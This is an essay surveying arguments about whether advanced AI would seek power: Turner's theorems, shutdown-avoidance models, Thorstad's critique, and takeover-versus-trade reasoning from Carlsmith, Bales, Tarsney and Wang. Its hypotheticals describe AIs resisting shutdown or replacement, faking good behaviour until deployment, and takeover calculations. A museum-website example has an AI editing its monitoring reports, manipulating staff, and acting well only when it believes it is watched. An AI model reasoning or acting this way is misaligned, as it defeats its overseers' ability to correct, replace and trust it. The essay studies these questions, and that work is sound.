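The result depends heavily on what the agent is choosing between. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game, the player begins with five possible actions. If climbing down the ladder is the only one that avoids death, an agent that assigns arbitrary values to the five actions and takes the highest-valued one will die for most choices of those values. An agent that instead assigns values to later outcomes, and knows which actions lead to them, will usually climb down. The same mathematics applies to both agents, but only the second tends to survive, because it uses a model of what its actions will cause.

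Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards outside that room can't affect what it does. If an algorithm has also explored the next three rooms, and stays in the first because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, then swapping the two rewards will make it leave. From examples like this they speculate that sufficiently advanced training would, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world, though the theorem doesn't prove this.

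In May 2023, Turner added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Reward changes a system during training, but the system need not end up pursuing reward as its goal. He thought the paper on retargetability handled this better.

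### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that a trained agent has learned some goal, which they represent as a reward function. Because training rules out many goals, they consider only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal.

Several goals can usually fit an agent's behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, the training levels always had a coin at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" led to the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

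Krakovna and Kramar model a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but it can revisit some other states and collect their rewards each time. Suppose shutdown is worth 5, and the only other state with any reward is worth 1 per visit, for a total of 3 after discounting. The agent should shut down, because 5 is more than 3. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 15. If there are *n* states that the agent can revisit like this, it should avoid shutdown under at least *n* goals for every goal under which it should accept it. Avoiding shutdown is therefore better under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90% if there are nine such states.

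The proof works because training does not determine the rewards in the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent cannot get from there to any state it visited in training, so they can swap the rewards freely without changing how well the goal fits the training data. They also assume that every fitting goal is equally likely. The result does not cover an agent that had met the same shutdown choice in training. It also excludes negative rewards, which could make an agent prefer shutdown to avoid further losses. Krakovna and Kramar list all of these as simplifying assumptions for later work to relax.

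### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems fall well short of supporting arguments about catastrophe, which depend on the claim that many kinds of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. His 2026 paper focuses on Turner and colleagues' result, though he expects much of his criticism to apply to its successors.

Thorstad first objects that the theorem shows that agents tend to avoid shutdown and preserve their options, not that an AI would try to disempower people. This tendency could explain why people would struggle to stop an AI that was already trying to do so. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent that puts itself in the best position to save whales or drink green tea is also seeking power. Following Gallow, Thorstad adds that getting rid of people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact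 with.

The best reply is to claim less for the theorem. Turner and colleagues themselves say that it does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Its result about avoiding shutdown could still be one step in a longer argument that separately explains why some agents would take resources from people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain this for agents that care too little about people, and Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. But making this reply means accepting that the theorem alone gives no reason to expect an AI to seek control over people.

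Thorstad's next objection is that developers could easily remove the threat. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Inside, it can move freely among harmless activities such as counting sheep. In the example with four end states, suppose going down led to nine Dreamland states instead of state 3, and the agent could stay in any of them. Nine of the twelve possible end states would then be in Dreamland, so a patient agent would go down for three-quarters of reward functions, which reverses the original result.

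Defenders of the theorem therefore face a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what they will do, which also undermines the original argument that they would avoid shutdown.

A defender can accept the second half of the dilemma and count only differences that the agent's goal could be about. An agent that wants to deliver coffee has no reason to care which sheep it is counting, but many reasons to care what happens in the office. For goals like that, staying active still keeps more worthwhile outcomes within reach. This reply seems good, but the conclusion no longer holds for goals in general, and it now depends on an assumption about which distinctions matter to the agent.

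Thorstad also criticises the resource model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a longer version of his argument. He finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat humanity badly. In the Bit Universe, the designers could give a large weight to the region where people live. He also suspects that such models describe a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it should not.

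Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer the point about weights. In the example above, making each 1 in region H worth twice as much as a 1 in region G saved the bits in H, but the agent still rearranged them. A large weight protects people only if the agent's idea of a good state for their region is close to theirs. As for the wise fool, an agent could fully understand why people object and still not care. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but wants an argument that AI systems would turn out that way, and the resource model does not contain one.

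Thorstad's deepest objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would have led it to do something else. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have had those other values. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra crime adds to the number of rearrangements that favour crime but barely changes the chance that he will commit one. He did not acquire his values at random as he grew up, and he argues that an intelligent AI would not acquire its values at random in training either.

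Krakovna and Kramar offer the best formal reply, which excludes goals that conflict with the agent's training. Their result makes the objection more precise but doesn't remove it. Among the remaining goals, they still treat every rearrangement as equally likely, which they can do only because the new situation has no connection to those in training. Thorstad expects broad training to leave far fewer such unconnected situations. He points out that language models understand a great deal about morality, and reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do during a long task with real tools, but it does count against the idea that training leaves an AI's values in new situations to chance.

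Another reply is that training might favour the wrong goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an AI with a misaligned goal that behaves well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour earns high rewards, which reinforce the misaligned goal, and it seeks power more openly once it detects that training is over. If this is right, the dangerous goals need not be a random sample. But this argument is about how training works, and it requires an AI that understands its supervisors and can tell training from deployment. None of the theorems establishes that an AI would have either ability.

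## The view that the forms of power depend on the goal and the situation

The theorems on power-seeking count goals or average over them, but an actual AI would have particular goals, abilities and a particular starting position. Levinstein and Rushing argue that which forms of power are worth having depends on these details. They distinguish three senses of "power" and think an AI would predictably seek only one of them.

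### Three senses of power

Resource control power is control over things that matter to people, including other people's decisions. The US president has a lot of it because he can move money and goods easily and direct what many other people do. Control over all the iron on Earth would count, but control over one of Jupiter's moons would not, however useful it was to an AI, because it would give the AI no influence over humanity's fate.

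Goal-robust power means being well placed to reach one fixed goal however circumstances turn out. Suppose two travellers take the same bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, she can still catch her flight. Chess players seek this kind of power in the opening, when they can't yet see how the game will end. They try to control the centre of the board because that will help against most of what their opponent might do. Near the end, with few pieces left, they can often work out a specific win, so they have less need for a generally strong position.

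What gives an agent goal-robust power depends on its goal and on what it can already do. Money is not especially useful to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car is much more useful to a commuter who can drive than to one who can't.

Goal-agnostic power is the ability to achieve many different goals, as judged by an observer who does not know which goal the agent has. Turner's POWER is one measure of it, averaging over the goals an agent might have. This concept is useful for forecasting, but an AI that knows its own goal has no reason to care how well it could pursue others.

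The presidency gives its holder more resource control power than anyone else has, but only some goal-agnostic power, because holding the office would interfere with goals such as playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. Whether it gives goal-robust power depends on what the president wants. Levinstein and Rushing point out that nearly everyone would accept an easy $10 million, while many people would go out of their way to avoid becoming president.

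Proponents of this view expect an AI with a distant goal to seek goal-robust power, because it cannot foresee everything that might go wrong. There are exceptions, such as when an AI prefers a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success. An AI would probably also want to survive, or to leave a successor with the same goal, at least until it had fully achieved that goal.

This view leaves open whether an AI would seek resource control power. An AI would do so only if controlling things that matter to people were a good way to reach its goal. Suppose an agent wants a Twitter account with 100,000 followers. It could become famous for something else, pay people to follow it, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force people to follow it. Knowing the goal alone isn't enough to predict which of these it would choose, because the choice also depends on its abilities and starting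 position.

An AI with internet access but no body might want people around to trade with, and its dependence on electricity could make a takeover harder. Seizing control could still be its best plan if people threatened its survival, or if it needed huge amounts of a raw material that people also needed. Levinstein and Rushing estimate a 25% probability that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

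### The AI that calculates pi

A stock example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi. On the usual view, it would take over silicon production and chip factories, and eventually turn as much of the universe as it could into computers. Levinstein and Rushing reply that this plan might be the fastest but not the most robust, because another superintelligence, an alien civilisation or some cosmic event could destroy the computers. The AI might do better to engineer microbes that calculate pi and can survive in any environment, and then spread them through the galaxy.

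Their second version of the case follows the AI's planning step by step. A planner starts from its goal, works out what would have to be true for the goal to come about, and then works out what each of those conditions requires. To keep calculating pi, the AI needs computers, so it needs someone to keep making and improving them despite environmental damage and other shocks. It may therefore decide to look after an economy that produces chips instead of seizing the factories. Levinstein and Rushing expect that repeating this step many times could lead an AI to place a high value on very strange things. Wang reaches a similar conclusion from the AI's world model.

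The example shows that an AI's goal alone does not determine which resources it would seize. But neither plan is clearly safe for people. Microbes designed to survive anywhere could do great damage on Earth even if the AI did not want to control anyone. Keeping an economy healthy for centuries would probably take much influence over governments and companies, which is resource control power by Levinstein and Rushing's definition. In that case, the robust plan would lead the AI to seek influence over people instead of ownership of factories.

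### When useful things are not worth pursuing

Gallow makes the question more formal by asking which choices an agent's desires would favour if they were drawn at random from all possible desires. This is a question about what the agent would pursue, which he and Thorstad both distinguish from what would be useful to it. He thinks the common phrase "the AI will be incentivised to get resources" conflates the two. If an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the delivery.

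Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligent agent would pay much lower costs for resources than people do, so it would be more willing to pursue them. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says its costs would be low is already assuming something about its desires. This seems only partly right, because costs depend not only on how much an agent minds spending time on a job, but also on whether its abilities let it finish in a second instead of an hour.

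Gallow models an agent's desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent better. The desires are drawn at random, and he makes three main assumptions about the draw. Every world has the same expected number, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and the numbers for different worlds are independent. His descriptions of worlds include what the agent did, since the agent might care about that too. It follows that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, if it must either work on its calculations or seize a data centre, there is a 50% chance that it will seize the data centre.

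When an agent has three or more options, or makes a series of decisions, Gallow finds some biases, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the values the agent assigns to worlds all come from the same bell curve. One act leads to a single world for certain, while two others each spread their probability evenly over four worlds. Averaging over four worlds tends to cancel out the highs and lows, so the value of the certain act is more likely to be extreme. It comes out best about 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30%. It is also the most likely to come out worst. Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources generally leaves less to chance. An agent that improves its own cognition might well leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it would choose afterwards.

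Another bias favours keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing its desires now would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it can choose whichever of *a* and *b* it prefers, without the change. If it changes them, it gets *a* with the change. Each of these three worlds is equally likely to be the best, so keeping its desires is the better choice two-thirds of the time. This calculation uses the agent's present desires to judge the change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

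The last bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine later ones, today's prize is the best of the ten only 10% of the time, so the agent will usually wait. This resembles Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open, but Gallow shows that it differs from a drive to survive. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Far more of its possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play, all else being equal.

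None of the three biases is a bias towards power or resources. Getting rid of people, for example, could leave an agent with more choices or with fewer. Gallow adds that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever choose either.

Sharadin (2024) criticises the thesis on different grounds. He examines two accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal and argues that accepting either one weakens the case for catastrophe.

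Gallow's most doubtful assumption is that learning how much an agent values one world reveals nothing about how much it values any other. An agent that wants paperclips will probably value a world with a million paperclips almost equally whether or not it bought a new machine first. Gallow's model treats the values of these two worlds as unrelated, so the agent could rate one very highly and the other very poorly. If the agent instead values similar worlds similarly, it is much more likely than not to favor an act that leads to more paperclips by a slightly different route.

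A reader of a draft objected that most random goals would make control over the future valuable. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident what random desires would favour in that case. He had proved that any two complete plans were equally likely to be preferred. He also asked his critics which distribution they would use instead, since he had chosen the most natural one he could find. His request is reasonable, because saying that similar worlds have similar values requires saying which similarities matter to the agent, and that is already partial knowledge of its goal.

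### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence and looks for a definition of power that would make it true. He treats an agent's position as a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

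Imagine a diner in a restaurant that serves soup, fish and pie. If the kitchen has only soup left, she has one lottery available, soup for certain. If she can order soup or fish, she can have either one for certain, or toss a weighted coin to choose between them with any odds she likes. If she can order all three, she can bring about any lottery over the three dishes.

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goal by assuming that swapping the values of any outcomes gives an equally likely goal, that every goal has some chance of being the agent's, and that the agent doesn't value all the outcomes equally. He then compares four ways of ranking positions by power.

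| Ranking | One position ranks above another if | What an agent with an unknown goal does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the lotteries of the other, and more | chooses it more often than not |
| Interiority | it offers all the lotteries of the other, with room to move in every direction from each | almost certainly chooses it |
| Permuted inclusion | it meets the inclusion test after some outcomes swap places | chooses it at least half the time |
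| Permuted interiority | it meets the interiority test after some outcomes swap places | chooses it more often than not |

A choice between two menus illustrates inclusion. One menu has soup and fish, and the other adds pie. If pie is the diner's favourite, which happens a third of the time, she picks the longer menu. Otherwise she has no reason to prefer either menu, so she picks one at random. Overall, she picks the longer menu two-thirds of the time.

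Interiority is more demanding. Suppose two restaurants each serve the same three dishes. One sends out a dish at random, while the other sends out the diner's chosen dish half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Any diner with a preference will go to the second restaurant, even if getting there involves a small sacrifice or risk. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power can similarly raise an agent's chance of success whatever its goal, though he admits that this is an idealisation.

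The same approach gives some support to other familiar instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival ranks at least as high as destruction under inclusion. Free information never removes a lottery either, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

This conflicts with Gallow, who gives survival no better than even odds, because he and Tarsney describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, an agent that survives and does nothing can reach the same outcome as it would if it were destroyed. In Gallow's model these are different worlds, and the agent might strongly prefer either one. Tarsney accepts that an agent could have preferences about its own actions, including an aversion to seeking power. In that case no form of power would attract every agent. But he argues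 that if people know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is just as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so such agents might still lean towards power on balance.

Real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, since most actions close off options that others leave open. The permuted rankings cover more cases because they don't depend on which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. Under these rankings, a menu with soup and fish ranks above one with only pie, because swapping pie for soup in the second menu makes it a subset of the first.

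But a ranking by permuted inclusion sometimes doesn't predict which option an agent will choose. Suppose one restaurant offers a single lottery with a 1/2 chance of soup, 1/3 of fish and 1/6 of pie. A second restaurant offers a choice between two lotteries, both with a 1/6 chance of pie. One has a 1/3 chance of soup and 1/2 of fish, and the other has a 1/6 chance of soup and 2/3 of fish. The second restaurant ranks higher because swapping soup and fish turns the first restaurant's lottery into one of the second's. Yet diners who prefer soup to fish will choose the first restaurant, those who prefer fish will choose the second, and the two preferences are equally likely.

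### Why no complete ranking predicts choice

All four rankings leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that any ranking that covers every pair will sometimes fail to predict which position an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose. This applies to any measure that fills the gaps by giving every position a number, such as the average of the highest probabilities the agent could give to each possible event.

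Suppose a restaurant has ten dishes and a diner gets two offers. With the removal offer, she removes one dish from the menu and gets one of the other nine at random. With the boost offer, she picks one dish, which then has a 3/12 chance of arriving, while each of the other nine has a 1/12 chance.

An easily pleased diner, who hates one dish and is equally happy with the rest, prefers the removal offer. If a liked dish is worth 1 and the hated dish 0, removal is worth 1 because it rules out the only bad result. The boost offer is worth 11/12 because there is still a 1/12 chance that she gets the hated dish. A demanding diner, who likes only one of the ten, prefers the boost offer because it gives her a 1/4 chance of getting the dish she likes, compared with 1/9 under removal.

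Any complete ranking is wrong for some population of diners, whether it puts removal above boost, puts boost above removal, or ranks them equal. An unknown diner will almost certainly choose removal if nearly all the diners who might walk in are easily pleased, and boost if nearly all are demanding. Both populations fit Tarsney's assumptions, as long as each dish is equally likely to be the odd one out and every other set of tastes keeps a tiny probability.

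The same result applies to the forms of power an AI might seek. An AI that would accept almost any future except a few disasters benefits most from protection, such as backups, secure hardware and the ability to block particular decisions. An AI that wants one rare outcome benefits more from whatever makes that outcome more likely, such as factories or research laboratories. Neither set is simply "more power" than the other. People would need to know something about an AI's goal, or the training that produced it, to predict which set the AI would prefer.

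POWER gives every state a number, but only after someone has chosen a probability distribution over goals. Tarsney's proof shows why that choice matters so much. The proof doesn't rule out good predictions about a particular kind of AI, if researchers can learn enough about the goals its training tends to produce.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the restaurant, a diner with absolute power can order any meal and be sure of getting it. The easily pleased diner and the demanding diner then both get a meal worth 1, so neither can do better with the removal offer or the boost offer. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal.

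Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice. But an agent's expected result changes only gradually as its options change, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would be nearly as attractive as absolute power. Tarsney expects this ability to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it.

He thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what an AI would do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is very risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet, private life.

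The exception concerns the amount of power more than its forms. An agent that could get absolute power would not need to choose between protection and production, since absolute power includes every form. But whether it got there by hacking, persuasion or building better technology would still depend on its situation.

### Whether an AI's gain is people's loss

An AI could gain a great deal of power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza, in Tarsney's sense. Their power would conflict only if they wanted different toppings and were unwilling to give way.

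Bales explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Power to do things is the capacity to carry out a wide range of actions. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may get rich and be able to do more, but her patients can do more as well. Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, so inferring directly from it that people would lose power confuses the two kinds.

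Bales describes three ways people could lose out. An AI dominates people if it has illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it. People are incapacitated if they can no longer build good lives for themselves. They are disenfranchised if humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. One of these can happen without the others. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and make all the decisions there.

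Bales suggests two reasons an AI might want power over people. It could use their labour, and it could stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. Both reasons apply most clearly to an AI of intermediate ability. A weak AI couldn't control people, while a very strong one might gain little from their work and face little threat from their resistance. Bales calls this intermediate range a "Goldilocks zone" but leaves open whether it exists, since any AI able to control people might already have no need to.

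AI systems could also harm people without wanting power over them. An AI that wants more of a metal could invent a better way to mine it, which may leave more for everyone, or it could steal the metal or buy up the easily mined deposits, which would leave other people with less. This danger would remain even if an AI became too strong to need or fear people, because they would still be using things it wanted.

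How much power an AI would take depends on the scope of its goal. Bales compares a trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, to one whose goal is to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The first could use almost any amount of resources and might treat even slight human interference as a threat, while the second has little reason to want much control. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals as broad as the first system's, but he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

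### Trade, law and seizure

An AI that wants something people have can buy it instead of taking it. Bales compares this to relations between countries. War causes heavy losses even for the winner, and countries that trade with each other lose more because fighting disrupts the trade. An AI that used force would also have to expect retaliation. People could try to shut it down, use the AI systems they still controlled against it, and form alliances.

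The same reasoning applies to law. People disagree about many things, but most get what they want by working, buying and making contracts, partly because courts and police make robbery too risky. An AI with unusual goals could do the same, in which case it would mainly want money, legal rights and a good reputation, and would have much less use for weapons or stolen passwords.

But trade does not guarantee peace. Bales cites research that found trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, but trade with many countries can raise it, because each country then depends less on any one partner. An AI that could get everything it needed from other AI systems might likewise have little reason to keep the peace with people. Bales adds that an AI could use economic pressure to gain power over people without violence, much as critics say powerful countries do through trade institutions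 and loans.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the case for trade depends on how hard it would be to seize power. He compares takeover with the AI's best alternative, which could be lawful trade. Suppose trade would bring an AI 95% of what it wants, a successful takeover would bring it everything, and a failed takeover would bring it nothing. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 95%. If a takeover were nearly certain to succeed and required nothing the AI was averse to, even a small advantage over trade would be enough to favor it.

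But for many agents, a takeover might have no advantage. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip repeatedly, but it would require a month away from home for hacking and construction work. They would do better to stay home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. An AI with several goals could be in a similar position, unless it was powerful enough to take over without giving anything up.

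In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that societies usually restrain people by shaping both their options and their motives. For example, they make crime difficult and teach children that it is wrong. He thinks this combination could also work for AI systems, especially those that are not yet fully superintelligent. It would not require an AI that people could trust with unlimited power, or one that would be harmless even with the worst possible motives.

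Carlsmith also doubts that the first superintelligent AI would necessarily be able to overpower everyone else. The world would already contain many slightly weaker AI systems, and people could have some of them working on computer security and monitoring the new one. But people would then depend on those systems. If the AIs meant to enforce the rules joined forces against people, or each stopped following instructions, he thinks the situation would look dire. Trade and law would protect people only as long as enough of the systems enforcing them remained on people's side.

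## The view that the forms of power depend on the AI's world model

The AI that calculates pi can decide to look after an economy only because its world model contains one. An AI can prefer trade to force only if it represents owners, prices and the risk of retaliation. Maomei Wang, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, questions whether future AI systems would have such models. In *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (AI and Society, published online August 2025), she uses the term "anthropomorphic assumption" for the belief that their world models will mirror our own.

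Critics of the power-seeking arguments often complain of anthropomorphism, but usually in a different sense from the one discussed here. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI systems that want to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about people than about language models. It opens with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television in 2024. In the story, OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it went to Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

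That complaint is about human motives, which Omohundro and Bostrom tried to keep out of their arguments by deriving the pursuit of survival and resources from the agent's goal. Wang's complaint is about human world models. To do what Harari describes, GPT-4 would need a model in which people solve puzzles for money, or at least something that plays the same part in its predictions, but it would not need an urge to survive.

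### The steps of the argument

Wang criticises arguments that infer from the instrumental convergence thesis that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems at least roughly as versatile as people, would seek power. These arguments then infer that this could harm society and, in the worst case, cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. People would be harmed because an AGI took particular things, such as money, energy or control of governments, and an AGI would plan to take those things only if it represented them and recognised their uses. Wang argues that the arguments therefore rely on a usually unstated assumption that AGIs would have world models like those of humans.

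Without that assumption, she argues, it is unclear whether AGIs would pursue the forms of power that the literature emphasises, or any familiar form at all. Her conclusion is about what people can justifiably infer, so an AGI with a very strange world model could still want money and computing power.

It is much easier to doubt that an AGI would seek some of the familiar forms of power than to doubt that it would seek any of them. An AGI that represented people poorly might not seek social influence but still seek electricity. Survival is probably the hardest form to rule out, because an agent that plans ahead has to represent, at least implicitly, that its later actions will affect the outcome. It is less certain what the agent would protect, since it might not identify itself with one machine.

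None of this refutes the instrumental convergence thesis. AGIs with different goals but the same non-human world model might all seek the same thing, and people might have no word for it. Gallow, and Levinstein and Rushing, mostly ask how a change in the goal or the situation affects what an agent pursues, while Wang asks about a change in the agent's model of the situation, which could affect what it pursues even if its goal stayed the same.

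Some versions of the argument state the assumption. Carlsmith limits his argument to agents with strategic awareness, so he can agree with Wang about agents that lack it. But this condition requires a reasonably accurate world model, and an accurate model need not resemble a human one. For example, people can predict a high tide at noon from a table of past tides or from a theory of gravity, but only the theory involves the Moon. Similarly, an AGI might predict what it could do with more computing power even if its model doesn't divide the world into computers, owners and prices.

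A non-human world model could differ from ours by leaving things out or by dividing the same things up differently. If the model leaves out a company's staff, the agent can't plan around them. But if it represents their behaviour as part of some larger pattern, the agent may plan around them very well, using concepts that nobody at the company would recognise.

### One website and four world models

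A hypothetical example (not Wang's) shows how much the world model can matter. A museum instructs an AI to keep its website online. The AI can send messages, run commands on the server and make payments from a small account. On Monday, the hosting company emails the AI to warn that a bill is overdue and that the site will go offline on Friday.

In one version, the AI's model includes the museum, its staff and the fact that they can replace the AI. The AI recognises the debt and pays it. Looking further ahead, it has reason to want familiar forms of power: a reserve of money, the password for the site's domain name, a backup server in another building and some influence over the staff.

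Whether this AI should resist being replaced depends on how well it expects its successor to perform. Suppose its goal is simply that the site stays online, whoever looks after it, and it expects to keep the site online for 990 of the next 1,000 days. If it expects a newer system to manage 998, it has a reason to help with the handover. If it expects the newer system to manage only 900, it has a reason to stay in place, which it must weigh against the risk that the staff catch it interfering.

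If the AI instead models only the text it exchanges, its model contains messages and regularities about which messages follow which, but no servers or staff. "The website is online" can then mean only something like a steady run of status reports containing the word "up". The email matters because messages like it tend to come before reports containing the word "down". The AI can prevent those reports by sending the payment command, which looks from the outside like paying a bill. It can also edit the program that writes the reports, which is just as good within its model because the model contains no website apart from the reports. The AI therefore has reason to control the flow of text, including the logs, the monitoring program and whatever determines which instructions arrive.

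This AI could also influence people even if its world model does not represent them. If messages that begin with an apology are often followed by ones that grant more access, it has reason to apologise, and the staff might later feel that it had manipulated them. But it could not plan for a decision that the staff made in the corridor and never wrote down.

An AI that takes its surroundings for a simulation might represent the museum, the staff and the bank account just as people do, but it also thinks that everything around it runs on a computer elsewhere and that someone is watching. What it has reason to control depends on which website its goal is about. If the goal is about the simulated site, the AI needs the simulation to keep running, so the most valuable thing to influence is the decision of whoever can stop it. The AI could behave as it thinks the watchers want, or look for a flaw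 that lets it affect the computer outside. If the goal is about a real website elsewhere, paying the simulated bill matters only because of what the watchers might conclude from it.

The AI need not be certain that it is in a simulation. Imagine that taking over the museum's main bank account would add 10 days online if the museum is real. In a simulation, the watchers would respond by ending the run, which would cost 100 days. If *q* is the probability the AI gives to being in a simulation, taking the account is worthwhile only if

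10(1 − q) > 100q

which means that *q* must be below 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that put the probability at 5% would take the account, and one that put it at 20% would leave it alone, even if they agreed about everything else. The belief could also make an AI less careful. If it wrongly thought that the museum was simulated and that nobody was watching, it might do things that it would avoid if it knew that real people would suffer.

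In the last version, the AI's world model contains nothing that corresponds to money or people. The AI learned this model from electrical and network measurements, and it predicts outages very well from a single quantity, K, that it calculates from them. In human terms, K combines the temperature of the server room, the timing of internet traffic, the load on the local power grid and the accountant's working hours. People have no name for this combination because they have never had a use for it. Because K predicts outages, the AI has reason to control it. The AI registers the hosting company's email as a disturbance in K and finds that a certain burst of data, which is in fact the payment command, removes the disturbance. It sends the burst and so pays the bill without any concept of money.

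Whether this AI is dangerous depends on what it has to do to keep K steady. It might only move the museum's backups to quieter hours, but it might also cut off a hospital to reduce the load on the power grid, because its model doesn't distinguish the hospital from a row of street lamps. A museum that watched only for attempts to gain money, computing power or influence could miss both actions.

The example also weakens the inference that an AI with an unfamiliar world model will behave in unfamiliar ways. The AI that models only text and the AI that tracks K can both spend money without representing it. In an economy that uses money, an agent that predicts well enough to get things done will probably discover some of the actions that people call earning and spending, however it represents them.

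But using money is different from seeking it as a form of power. People save because they know that money can buy many things later, including things they don't yet know they will need. The AI that tracks K might send the payment command whenever K is disturbed and never build up a reserve, because nothing in its model connects a bank balance today with a wide range of options next year. To seek money as a general-purpose means, it would need to represent that connection in some form.

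### What happens to the case for catastrophe

Wang concludes that her argument casts doubt on the existing arguments that instrumental convergence leads to existential threats, since an AGI might not seek the things those arguments assume it would. She also concludes that an AGI with a non-human world model could identify forms of power that no existing list includes, which she considers an underappreciated risk.

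A simple calculation shows why doubt about the usual argument does not by itself make a catastrophe less likely. For an AGI that seeks power of some kind, let *f* be the probability that it seeks familiar forms. Let *a* be the probability of catastrophe if it does, and *b* the probability of catastrophe if it seeks only unfamiliar ones. The overall probability is

f × a + (1 − f) × b

In the usual argument, *f* is close to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 30%. If *f* is 1, the overall risk is also 30%. Lowering *f* to 50% cuts the risk to 15% if unfamiliar forms of power are harmless, but leaves it at 30% if they are as dangerous as the familiar ones. If *f* and *b* are both 50%, the risk rises to 40%. Wang's argument is a reason to lower *f*, but it can't be used to work out *b*, because *b* concerns things nobody has thought of.

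There are some reasons to think *b* is low. An AI might want something that people don't need, like the moon of Jupiter in Levinstein and Rushing's example. An AI that left people out of its model would also struggle to keep control for long once they decided to stop it, because it couldn't anticipate them changing passwords, cutting cables or setting traps. It could still do terrible damage before anyone noticed, but surprising people once probably wouldn't be enough to disempower humanity permanently. This second reason does not apply to an AI that predicts people's behaviour accurately using concepts of its own.

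On the other hand, people have built their safeguards around familiar forms of power. Banks look out for theft and companies restrict access to their computers, but nobody guards K. An unfamiliar form of power may also depend on ordinary resources. The AI that cut off the hospital did so because K depended on a grid that the patients also needed. It had no interest in electricity for its own sake or in power over the patients.

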